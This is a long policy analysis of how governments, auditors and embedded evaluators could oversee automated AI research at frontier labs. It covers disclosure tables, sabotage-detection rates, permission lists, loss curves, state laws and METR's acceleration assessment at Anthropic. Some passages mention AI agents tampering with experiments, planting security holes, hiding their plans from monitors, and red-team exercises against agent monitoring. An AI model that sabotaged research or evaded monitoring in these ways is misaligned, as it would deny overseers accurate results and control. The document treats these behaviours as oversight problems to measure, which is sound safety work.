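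VandeHei takes a more favourable view. The administration has already rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, which VandeHei likens to "a secret regulatory regime", and VandeHei says the handling of the encryption problem "seems like smart, proactive thinking". VandeHei may be right, since the NSA has expertise that few other agencies can match, and a public argument over the weaknesses could have helped attackers. But no independent reviewer has reported on whether the pause reduced any risk, so readers can rely only on the judgement of the people who imposed it and the journalists they spoke to.

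### Disclosing the problem but not the method

The cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026) accepts that researchers should be careful about publishing discoveries that threaten systems in use, since defenders need time to respond. But Goldwasser objects to slowing the research itself, because people trust a cryptographic system when experts have tried hard to break it and failed, and because nobody can keep a mathematical discovery inside one country or a few laboratories.

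Anthropic and OpenAI cited this argument in their joint statement, although both had reportedly paused some of the work it defends. Goldwasser also has a commercial interest, having co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the argument doesn't depend on it. One of Reuters' sources said the pause set Anthropic back nearly two months, while some estimates place Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still thinks the government was right to take control of the matter, but he described encryption as something of a special case because of the government's strong interest in it.

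Goldwasser's case against a pause applies less well to automated AI research. The weaknesses in encryption existed before anyone found them, and a pause leaves them for an adversary to find. Any dangerous system that automated AI research produces would be a new danger, so stopping the research could prevent or delay it. Foreign competition is still an objection to a pause, but Goldwasser's point about the value of testing is mainly a reason to continue safety research.

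The advice on disclosure is easier to apply. A company could report that its agents had tampered with experiments, how often this happened and whether monitoring caught it, without explaining how the agents did it. It could also report that a new training method had greatly reduced the computing power it needed, while keeping the method secret.

Someone would still have to verify such reports, which is sometimes easy in cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature system, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic could publish the details because neither attack affected systems in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone can check a complete attack like the one on HAWK by running the code, but a subtle speed-up like the AES result needs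 expert attention. Even a machine-checked proof is useful only if someone has stated the theorem correctly.

A company with a complete attack could even prove that it worked without revealing the method, by recovering a secret key that an outsider had created. There is no similar test for a claim that AI has doubled the speed of research. A reviewer would have to examine records of many projects and judge what would have happened without AI, which is much closer to what the oversight board did with the NSA's 12 cases.

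### Why company secrets are different

The comparison with government secrets fails partly because no law gives an outsider a general right to a briefing from an AI developer. Rockefeller had a right to be told something because of his office, and the law gave the oversight board access to agencies' records. Some laws require AI companies to report particular things, and evaluators who work inside a company can publish what their agreements allow. Beyond that, a company can refuse to brief anyone or choose whom to brief. Congressional committees can subpoena a company, but they have to know roughly what to ask for.

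Governments and companies also have different reasons for secrecy. Governments are supposed to classify information to protect the public, though they sometimes do it to avoid embarrassment. A company may legitimately keep a training method from competitors, but it may also want to hide a safety failure from customers or investors. Reviewers should therefore be more willing to question a company's claim that it can't share something than a government's.

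Security clearances are meant to identify people who might betray their country, not people who might later join a rival company or buy its shares. Few people understand frontier AI research well enough to review it, and many of them have worked for a developer or might want to. Reviewers of company secrets would need rules on investments and future jobs as well as a duty of confidentiality. Requiring US clearances would also exclude many foreign experts. One of Reuters' sources said that some non-American cryptographers might even be forbidden to see their own work.

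The British rule from 2009 could be adapted to companies. If a developer relied on secret test results to get permission for something, the government could require it to disclose enough for critics to respond, and ignore the results if it refused. This would give companies a reason to share evidence when they need permission, but not when they can automate their research without it.

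## What developers can disclose, and to whom

Even if a company needs no permission to automate its research, it can publish facts about the automation, and a government can order it to. Some facts are safe to publish, while others are safe to share only with a few officials or auditors. Structured information access means setting fixed rules for who sees which internal information, in what form, and what they may then publish.

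### A schedule for three audiences

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of automated AI research and rate how sensitive each one is. They recommend that governments collect four of them confidentially: AI's role in high-stakes decisions, attempts at subversion, the division of computing power, and the share of spending that goes to computing power. The table uses their ratings and covers disclosure to three audiences: the public, governments, and evaluators with deep access to a company.

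| Measure | Sensitivity | What the public gets | Who gets the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's scores on research tasks | Low | All results | Evaluators |
| AI, people and mixed teams compared on the same tasks | Low to moderate | All results | Evaluators |
| Share of planted sabotage that monitoring catches | Low to moderate | The overall rate | Evaluators, who see how each attack worked |
| Tests for misbehaviour such as deception | Low to moderate | All results | Evaluators |
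| Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given score | Low to moderate | An industry average | Government |
| Staff estimates of how much AI helps | Low | Results by type of team | Evaluators |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | High | A short summary | Government and evaluators |
| How researchers spend their time | Low to moderate | Broad categories | Evaluators |
| Defects in AI-made work, by level of review | Moderate to high | The trend | Government and evaluators |
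| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Moderate to high | Number and severity | Government and evaluators |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Moderate to high | Headcount by team | Government |
| Division of computing power | High | An industry total | Government and evaluators |
| Computing power's share of research spending | Moderate | An industry average | Government |
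| What AI may do without approval | Moderate to high | A one-page summary | Evaluators |

When only a few companies contribute to an industry average, it protects each company's figures less than it seems to. If there are three developers, each can subtract its own figure and learn the combined total of the other two. The list of results to be published should also be fixed in advance, since companies will readily publish strong results and may leave out weak ones.

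### Computing power and money

How a company divides its computing power is probably the most informative measure of how far automation has gone. A company uses its chips to train models, run experiments, serve customers and run models for its own staff. If the staff's use grows much faster than the customers' use, AI is probably doing more of the research. If both grow together, the company may just be getting bigger. But a more efficient model can do the same work with less computing power, so the staff's share could fall while automation rises. Companies may also classify the same job differently.

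Rivals could use these figures to learn how much computing power a company has and how productively the company uses it. In 2024, many developers stopped publishing even the total computing power they used for training. A government that received the figures in confidence could use them to enforce limits on pace. For instance, officials with these figures would have seen computing power move to other models when OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August 2026.

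Computing power's share of research spending is easier to report, because companies already keep the accounts:

capital share = (computing costs for research / total research spending) × 100

If AI takes over work that people used to do, the share of a company's spending that goes to computing power should rise, but it can also rise for other reasons. Suppose a company spends $8 billion on computing power and $2 billion on everything else, including salaries, a share of 80%. If the price of computing power rises by half, the share becomes 86% with no more automation than before. An unusually large training run would have a similar effect. Disclosing this share reveals little about a company's methods, so it suits a government that wants an easily obtained signal of when to look more closely, but it is too ambiguous to justify a halt.

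### Who makes the decisions

Chan and colleagues propose surveying staff about AI's influence on each important decision they make, such as approving a large training run or a model's release. The survey would ask whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted almost unchanged, and how people checked its work. The answers would help a government determine which decisions people must make themselves. But researchers may understate AI's role to protect their reputations, and the survey can't establish whether the decisions were good. Detailed answers would also reveal a company's strategy.

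Permission lists are easier for non-experts to use. In them, a company writes down what its AI systems may do, such as changing the code behind its products or starting a training run, and what human approval each action needs. A citizens' assembly could read a one-page version and choose which actions should always need a person's approval. The full list might help an attacker, so it should go only to evaluators.

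Practice can differ from the list, because staff may grant exceptions freely or approve requests without reading them. Evaluators can look for this by comparing the list with the survey. If every training run needs human approval but researchers report that they nearly always adopt the AI's recommendation unchanged, the approval may be a formality, or the recommendations may be good. Evaluators would have to examine some of the decisions to find out.

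### What goes wrong

Attempts by AI to sabotage experiments, plant security holes or manipulate test results matter most for deciding when work should stop. But counts of them are easy to misread, because a company can count only what it catches. Suppose company A's AI systems make 20 attempts and it catches 90% of them, while company B's make 40 and it catches 30%. A reports 18 incidents and B reports 12, so B looks safer despite having twice as many attempts and much worse monitoring.

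Evaluators can correct for this by telling an AI system to attempt sabotage in a realistic test environment and measuring how often the company's monitoring catches it. Dividing the number of reported incidents by this detection rate gives the true figures of 20 and 40. Real estimates would be rougher, since an AI system that hides its own plans may be harder to catch than one following instructions to misbehave, and an agent that misunderstood its task can also look like a saboteur. Companies should still publish the detection rate with the incident count, because the count alone makes companies with better monitoring look worse. Officials and evaluators also need the details, but publishing them could expose weaknesses that the company hasn't yet fixed.

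An oversight retrospective covers ordinary mistakes. The company takes a random sample of AI-made work, such as code changes and analyses of experiments, and records who reviewed each item, what defects emerged and when. If defects become more common at the same level of review, the work needs more checking. As a limited example, Anthropic has estimated how many past claude.ai bugs automated checks would have caught.

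Retrospectives are the best evidence on how much human review to require, but they take the most effort. Experts can disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific analysis, and some flaws are found long after the work is finished. Comparing defects in work that received different amounts of review can also mislead. If people review the riskiest work most carefully, that work could have more defects than work nobody reviewed. The results could embarrass a company, so evaluators should choose the sample.

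### How much is too much

None of these measures has a set level that counts as too high, which is Bodkin and colleagues' main criticism. They also object that most of the measures lag behind events, which Chan and colleagues acknowledge.

Amdahl's law makes it even harder to choose a level. As AI's share of the work rises from 95% to 99%, the limit on the speed-up rises from 20 times to 100 times. That increase of four percentage points could be the most important change in a company's report, even though it would look minor.

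Bodkin and colleagues' comprehension audit replaces the number with a grade. Auditors who have spent months learning a company's methods choose a piece of work and prepare questions before telling the staff responsible for it. The meeting follows too soon for anyone to cram. Staff may use AI to find documents but not to answer the questions. The grade is a pass, a conditional pass with a deadline for improvement, or a failure, and a single critical gap in understanding means failure. If the company doesn't hold the meeting in time, the work is paused.

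Auditors can find a widespread problem without examining everything. If a share f of a company's projects would fail, the chance that n random audits include at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If a quarter of projects would fail an audit, auditing 17 at random gives a 99% chance of finding at least one of them. If only 5% would fail, auditors would need to check 90 for the same chance, so in practice they would have to look for suspicious projects instead of picking at random.

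Bodkin and colleagues examined public code from 224 organisations to see whether human attention is already declining. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by 64% on changes with traces of AI use and by 54% on others. But the typical regular contributor was submitting nearly three times as much code by the end of that period, which would have lowered the rate by about 65% if reviewers had written the same number of comments as before. Each line therefore gets less scrutiny, but reviewers may be working as hard as they did before. Open-source projects may also differ from work inside AI companies.

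An audit still needs a standard, because someone has to decide which gaps are critical. But it helps non-experts because they can understand what a failure means. Full reports would go to the company's leaders and whoever oversees the company, possibly a regulator, and the public would get redacted versions. The grades reveal few secrets, so companies could publish all of them.

### OpenAI's loss curve

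In November 2026 OpenAI published something that AI companies usually keep to themselves. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a huge body of text. Researchers measure its success on text that they have held back:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

Here N is the number of tokens, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. L is the pretraining loss, and lower is better. It can also be expressed as perplexity, which is e^L. A loss of 0.7 means a perplexity of about 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

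In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledged that the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but considered shared safety measures more urgent. He proposed that companies agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and stay within those limits until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, used data on 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on OpenAI's own code. They calculated that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggested that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. On that account, loss could have started falling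 much faster even if AI had done little to speed up the work. The change may therefore be weaker evidence that research has accelerated than it looks.

The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the curve's shape was a measurement artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) considers this unlikely but possible, and notes OpenAI's admission that it had set aside only a small amount of data for the test. Figures for the computing power behind each model would help outsiders judge whether the shape is real. OpenAI's release was valuable mainly because it gave outsiders something specific to argue about and showed what else they needed.

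It also prompted another disclosure twelve days later, when *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss curve "in kind". The curve included three models that Anthropic had not released, according to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit, which 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) describes in detail. Loss does not measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it practises tasks and gets feedback. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of general ability. GPT-4.5 scored lower than o3 (137 compared with 149) but would have hit a limit sooner because its loss was lower.

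Companies could also change their training in ways that make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. A limit on pretraining alone would encourage them to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways.

Comparing companies is also difficult. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token. If two models have the same total loss of 1.2 on a word, the one that treats it as one token has a loss of 1.2 per token, while the one that splits it in two averages 0.6. Measuring loss per character would remove this distortion, but companies would still have to test their models on the same text.

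A panel of non-experts could require companies to report loss alongside other measures that are harder to game all at once, though it could not sensibly choose a loss of 0.70 over 0.68 as a limit. Kaplan wants companies to track general ability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026) likewise argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that AI's share of development work and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance.

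### What silence reveals

Once one company publishes a figure, people start to wonder why others don't. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that if sellers can withhold information about their products but can't lie, buyers should assume the worst about a seller who withholds it.

The same reasoning applies to an acceleration factor, the current rate of AI progress divided by the rate in a stated earlier period. Suppose that outsiders think a company's factor is equally likely to be 1.2, 1.6, 2.0 or 2.4, and that every company wants to look slow to avoid regulation.

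1. If every company stays silent, outsiders assume the average, 1.8. A company at 1.2 looks faster than it is, so it publishes.
2. A silent company must now be at 1.6, 2.0 or 2.4, which average 2.0. A company at 1.6 therefore publishes.
3. That leaves 2.0 and 2.4, with an average of 2.2, so a company at 2.0 publishes.
4. A company at 2.4 gains nothing by publishing. Outsiders can infer its factor from its silence.

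Legitimate secrecy weakens this inference. Suppose that half of all companies, whatever their speed, have a good reason not to publish, such as a security risk, and that outsiders can't tell which ones. Companies without such a reason still publish if they are at 1.2 or 1.6. Those at 2.0 stay silent, because publishing would reveal a factor above the 1.93 or so that outsiders now estimate for a silent company. The chance that a silent company is at 2.4 is only one in three, up from one in four before anybody published.

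If only a fifth of companies have a good reason for secrecy, those at 2.0 publish again, and the chance that a silent company is at 2.4 rises to five in eight. An independent reviewer who rejected bad excuses could therefore make silence much more informative without revealing any secrets.

The argument also assumes that the company knows its own factor. A company that never measures it can honestly report nothing, so a duty to publish does little good unless the company must also measure. Outsiders also need some way to check the figure, because companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention, as Chan and colleagues warn.

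The weakest part of the argument is its account of companies' motives. A company may want to look slow to regulators but fast to investors, so it could be staying silent to hide either fast or slow progress. OpenAI volunteered data that made its progress look faster, which the model doesn't predict for a company that fears only regulation.

Competition has not made companies consistently open. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although the index had changed some of its criteria. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Evidently, too few customers or investors treated nondisclosure as bad news to make developers consistently disclose more.

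### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, sets one of the clearest legal duties on internal use. A large developer must publish how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from "the internal use of its frontier models" (quoted in Chan et al.), including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of this risk, normally every three months. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

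Companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years. This helps somewhat in testing whether the secrecy is legitimate. But the law gives evaluators no right of access, and a company could comply without publishing any figure for how much of its research AI does.

SB 53's definition of a frontier model may also be too narrow, because it covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, used less than that in a single training run. Some of these models may still qualify because SB 53 also counts later training, but a threshold based on computing power will miss more models as training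 becomes more efficient.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is broadly similar to California's law. Under the version agreed at signing, it takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois has also passed a transparency law.

The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to models that companies put on the European market. Developers of the most powerful models (presumed to include any trained with more than 10^25 operations) must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and document the computing power they used for training. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Most of these duties may therefore not apply to a model that a company keeps for its own researchers, even if it is the company's most capable one.

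US federal policy relies largely on voluntary commitments. Altman, quoted in *Don't Worry About the Vase*, says companies agreed under a White House accord to set standards and best practices for safety. Amodei calls for binding rules in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The rules would require testing of powerful models by qualified outsiders for four kinds of risk, including automated research that could accelerate the other three, and would let the government block a model's deployment.

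This would go well beyond disclosure, but blocking deployment would still miss internal use. Bodkin and colleagues point out that recent serious incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic involved unreleased models. A legislature could close much of this gap by requiring a company to file a report when it first uses a model for its own research. It could adopt that rule without knowing how capable the model is.

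### Showing everyone everything

All these rules assume that someone can decide in advance which facts matter. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, argues that outsiders often can't. Cotra works at METR, which sent companies a questionnaire for a report on the risk of losing control of AI. Each question needed an obvious connection to that risk, so METR could not make open-ended requests such as "describe your training process in detail". Lawyers and communications staff examined the answers, and only a few people at METR could discuss all the evidence until the companies finished their redactions months later. When a wider group could discuss it, they raised considerations the small group had missed.

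Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an agreement between the US and China, would let anyone see almost anything that an AI researcher can see, including training code and experimental results, and run the same experiments. Companies would still protect customer data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

Cotra thinks this would make rules much easier to write and enforce. Outsiders could look at what a company was doing and object, so lawmakers would not have to anticipate every loophole. Researchers at rival companies would be especially good at noticing violations. Secret loyalties, meaning hidden instructions that make a model serve one person or company, would also be much harder to build into systems that governments depend on.

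Cotra concedes that governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable intellectual property, and that the US would lose much of its lead over China. Under Plan A, China would open its research too, but the US could not safely go first without a way to check that China had followed.

Publishing training methods could also help people who would use them dangerously. Keeping the weights secret would not stop a well-funded group from training its own model, and judging by McCandlish's figures, such a group might need less computing power than many people assume. Bodkin and colleagues think that serious self-improvement still depends on frontier models, large datasets and a great deal of computing power, which would limit who could exploit the methods. This limit would be weaker for governments and large companies, which can afford all three.

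It is uncertain whether openness would speed up research or slow it down. Companies would have less reason to pay for discoveries that competitors could copy immediately, but every developer could combine everyone else's best methods. A government that wanted to slow automated AI research would therefore need limits on the research as well as openness.

Total transparency would let far more experts examine the evidence, and companies could no longer choose which of them had access. Non-experts still couldn't read the training code, and the argument over OpenAI's loss curve suggests that experts would still disagree about what they saw. Cotra expects that governments will probably have to settle for a more limited system, in which outside auditors see much of the evidence and the public sees what the auditors are allowed to publish.

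## Evaluators who work inside the companies

AI companies began to set up this more limited system in 2026, before any law required it, by bringing in embedded evaluators. These are outside assessors who work inside a company with access to internal systems, documents or staff. Until then, outside evaluators had mostly tested models that a company was about to release. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says an embedded evaluator can also watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about how to build and release it, and question employees.

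To reach a public conclusion from private evidence, the company and the evaluator first agree on a question and on what the evaluator may see. The evaluator studies the data, interviews staff and writes up a judgement. The company then redacts the draft, and the evaluator publishes the rest, ideally with a note on whether the missing parts mattered. Readers can check only what is published, so they have to rely on the evaluator's competence and independence for everything else.

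### The promises of autumn 2026

In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026, Amodei urged AI developers to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (quoted in Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). Amodei also committed Anthropic to embedding evaluators, and Altman made a matching pledge for OpenAI.

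Anthropic also signed the White House accord, which commits companies to working with outside auditors or evaluators. As Anthropic describes it, this pledge is looser than Amodei's, because a company could keep it by hiring an auditor who never sees a training run.

Anthropic first partnered with Accenture, a consulting firm, on 18 September. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, is to test models and their safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team access like an employee's. It was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access,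 according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

OpenAI reached its own agreements with evaluators in November, including one with Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation.

METR already had some experience of this work. Its *Updates* list a March report on a three-week attempt by one of its staff to defeat Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents. A METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, later did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its working systems, but that METR has not verified this.

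### What the terms allow

Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay for them. Arrangements therefore vary considerably.

| Arrangement | Task | Staff and time | Money | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's acceleration assessment at Anthropic | Estimate how far AI speeds up the company's research | About two and a half full-time staff for just over 11 weeks | No payment, but free use of Anthropic's models | METR decides its conclusions; Anthropic may redact anything non-public |
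| METR's team at Anthropic | Assess risks | Six people, from October 2026 | METR accepts no payment for its work | Anthropic has no veto over the risk analysis but may require some redactions |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Test models and safeguards | Investment planned over five years | Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion | Anthropic was still working out many details in September |
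| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | Find holes in the monitoring of agents | Two people for three weeks | METR accepts no payment for its work | METR published the findings in October |

A Japanese news report, 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, says the team of six has company hardware, a place to work, and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Some coverage focused on the lack of a veto. A French report, Boero (2026), *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, adds in its headline that the company will not be able to silence them.

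A company that cannot stop an evaluator from publishing "the risk is low" or "the risk is high" can still remove the reasons, and without them the public has little more than it got from the legislators who attended secret briefings. The most useful protection in METR's terms is that METR may always disclose whether Anthropic used its right to redact, and whether any finding depended significantly on what Anthropic removed. Readers then at least know which conclusions they are taking on trust.

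Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has a different kind of limit, because OpenAI must attest to some of Apollo's statements. Having a company confirm facts about its own systems is reasonable, since an outsider can misread a log or a chart. But OpenAI could delay an unwelcome statement by being slow to attest to it, and the public might take a missing attestation for a denial. A fixed deadline would reduce the problem, as would a right to publish the statement anyway, marked as disputed.

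Agreements also have to cover evaluators' conversations with employees. Employees will say less to an evaluator if they expect a manager to read the notes, but a company can't correct a misunderstanding in notes it never sees. One solution is to let the company check quoted facts without being told who supplied them, though in a small team the source may be obvious.

Anthropic says independent evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR easily meets the financial condition. It is funded by donations, and in August it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. Accenture's independence is harder to judge. Its business includes helping companies and governments deploy AI, so it has an interest in those clients trusting the products, and Anthropic had not said who would eventually pay for the evaluations.

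Besides money, evaluators depend on companies for access, without which they have nothing to evaluate. METR has said that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Job prospects can also create conflicts of interest. One member of the METR team had talked to Anthropic about a role, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work, which is about as much as such a small field can do.

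### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of acceleration, published on 5 November 2026, is the fullest test so far of what the public can learn about automated AI research from embedded evaluation. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, called the access "unprecedented". The access included measurements from both main stages of training and the company's forecasts for a future model.

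Access still had limits. According to Brinsa (2026), *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. Midway through, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. The loss matters because this division is one of the measures that Chan and colleagues wanted governments to collect, and a company that promises to put safety first has an obvious reason to prefer its own account of it.

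Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

### The part readers can check

The published evidence for this is mainly a benchmark trend. Epoch AI, a research group, combines scores from many tests into a single index of general ability, and Anthropic keeps its own version, called AECI. METR compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025. In its main analysis, the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic made roughly as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old rate.

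That interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumption about how difficulty is spread across the test questions. METR tried other reasonable choices and got results from 1.1 to 2.9, and the low end would leave hardly anything to explain. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

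Including models from every developer lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. The slope before October 2025 is also a weak point, because if Anthropic had an unusually slow spell in those months, a return to normal would look like acceleration.

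The strongest evidence in the public case came from unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The newer internal models lie on the faster trend, which makes a lasting change more likely. Including them also raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9. METR dated each model by the day most Anthropic employees could use it, to put unreleased and public models on the same timeline.

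Anthropic's benchmarks are also becoming saturated. The best models already get nearly everything right, so their scores have little room to rise and could fail to show further acceleration. All these tasks also have answers that someone can grade, and METR is uncertain how far the gains carry over to work in the wider world.

### How much of it is due to AI

A benchmark trend can show that progress sped up but not why. METR guesses that AI causes most of the present acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain.

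METR thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large part when progress first sped up in late 2025, and that AI had become the main factor by October 2026. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. One researcher told the team that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the cause.

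In informal polls on the company's Slack, staff who voted with emoji gave a much higher figure. They estimated that the best internal model sped up their own work about 12 times on average. METR rightly treated this as very loose evidence, since people overestimate such things and keen users may be more likely to vote. But a 12-fold speed-up for individuals could still be consistent with a twofold speed-up for the company.

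Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows why. Cotra was not on the METR team that did the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. The argument treats a model's capability as the product of two things, the computing power used to train it and "compute multipliers", meaning improvements in method that get more out of the same computing power. If the multipliers grow at rate m and training compute at rate c, capability grows at m + c. Doubling that total while c stays the same requires the multipliers to grow at

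2(m + c) − c = 2m + c

which is 2 + c/m times their old rate. If c is between half of m and all of it, methods have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which is the range Cotra considers reasonable. Cotra then widens it to between 2 and 3, because AI may not be responsible for all of the acceleration.

Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as their own time. In a simple model in which the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by the square root of computing power. If computing power stays fixed, discovering improvements two to three times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra raises this estimate to about 10 times, because the easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster.

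The result is close to the Slack figure, but that agreement depends heavily on the assumption that labour and computing power matter equally. If labour had an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, the same speed-up in discovery would need only 2.7 to 4.8 times as much labour. Cotra describes the estimate as very uncertain. The calculation does show that a large gain for each researcher can shrink to a modest gain for the whole company, much as Amdahl's law suggests.

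Cotra also argues that the acceleration could compound, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found that AI still could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". Whether the acceleration will compound depends on bottlenecks, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis.

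### Just under two

The assessment also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private writing. Anthropic published a risk report in August 2026. Its main point, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), was that AI was making the company's research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI.

The private version, which METR read, was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private report's figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 from one leading indicator. Brinsa reports that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

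Nobody should care about the difference between 1.97 and 2 as a measurement, since the uncertainty is many times larger. It matters because Anthropic had put a threshold at two. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own set of safety rules, defines a level of "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarises the version in force since July, Anthropic meets it under two conditions:

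1. It observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research.
2. The doubling is plausibly due to AI automating research, not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Anthropic told readers "Not yet by a factor of 2", which put it on the safe side of a line, but its private wording to METR indicated that it did not really know which side it was on.

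In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the assessment, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These findings are consistent, because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low, so that a company has time to prepare.

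However, the public heard about it late. Nearly four months passed between 15 July and METR's review, about as long as time horizons now take to double. In the same week, Anthropic told prospective investors in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra interprets METR's assessment to mean that the company had already met it.

Cotra may be right, but the argument is not conclusive. METR used the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline, but the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. The months before October 2025 may have been slow for Anthropic, and a faster baseline would bring the factor below two.

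"Twice" can also mean either twice the old rate of progress or twice the rate there would be without AI. METR guesses that progress has doubled and that AI accounts for 80% of the increase. If so, progress without AI would be running at 1.2 times its old rate, and AI makes it 2/1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast as it would otherwise be. Anthropic could then truthfully say that AI had not doubled the speed of its research, even though its overall progress had reached twice the old rate. A threshold for automated AI research has to specify which baseline it uses, and someone other than the company should decide whether the company has met it.

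According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust may request an external review of the risk report but had not done so. Mowshowitz thought it should next time. METR did its review under its own arrangement with the company.

### A sound conclusion from poor evidence

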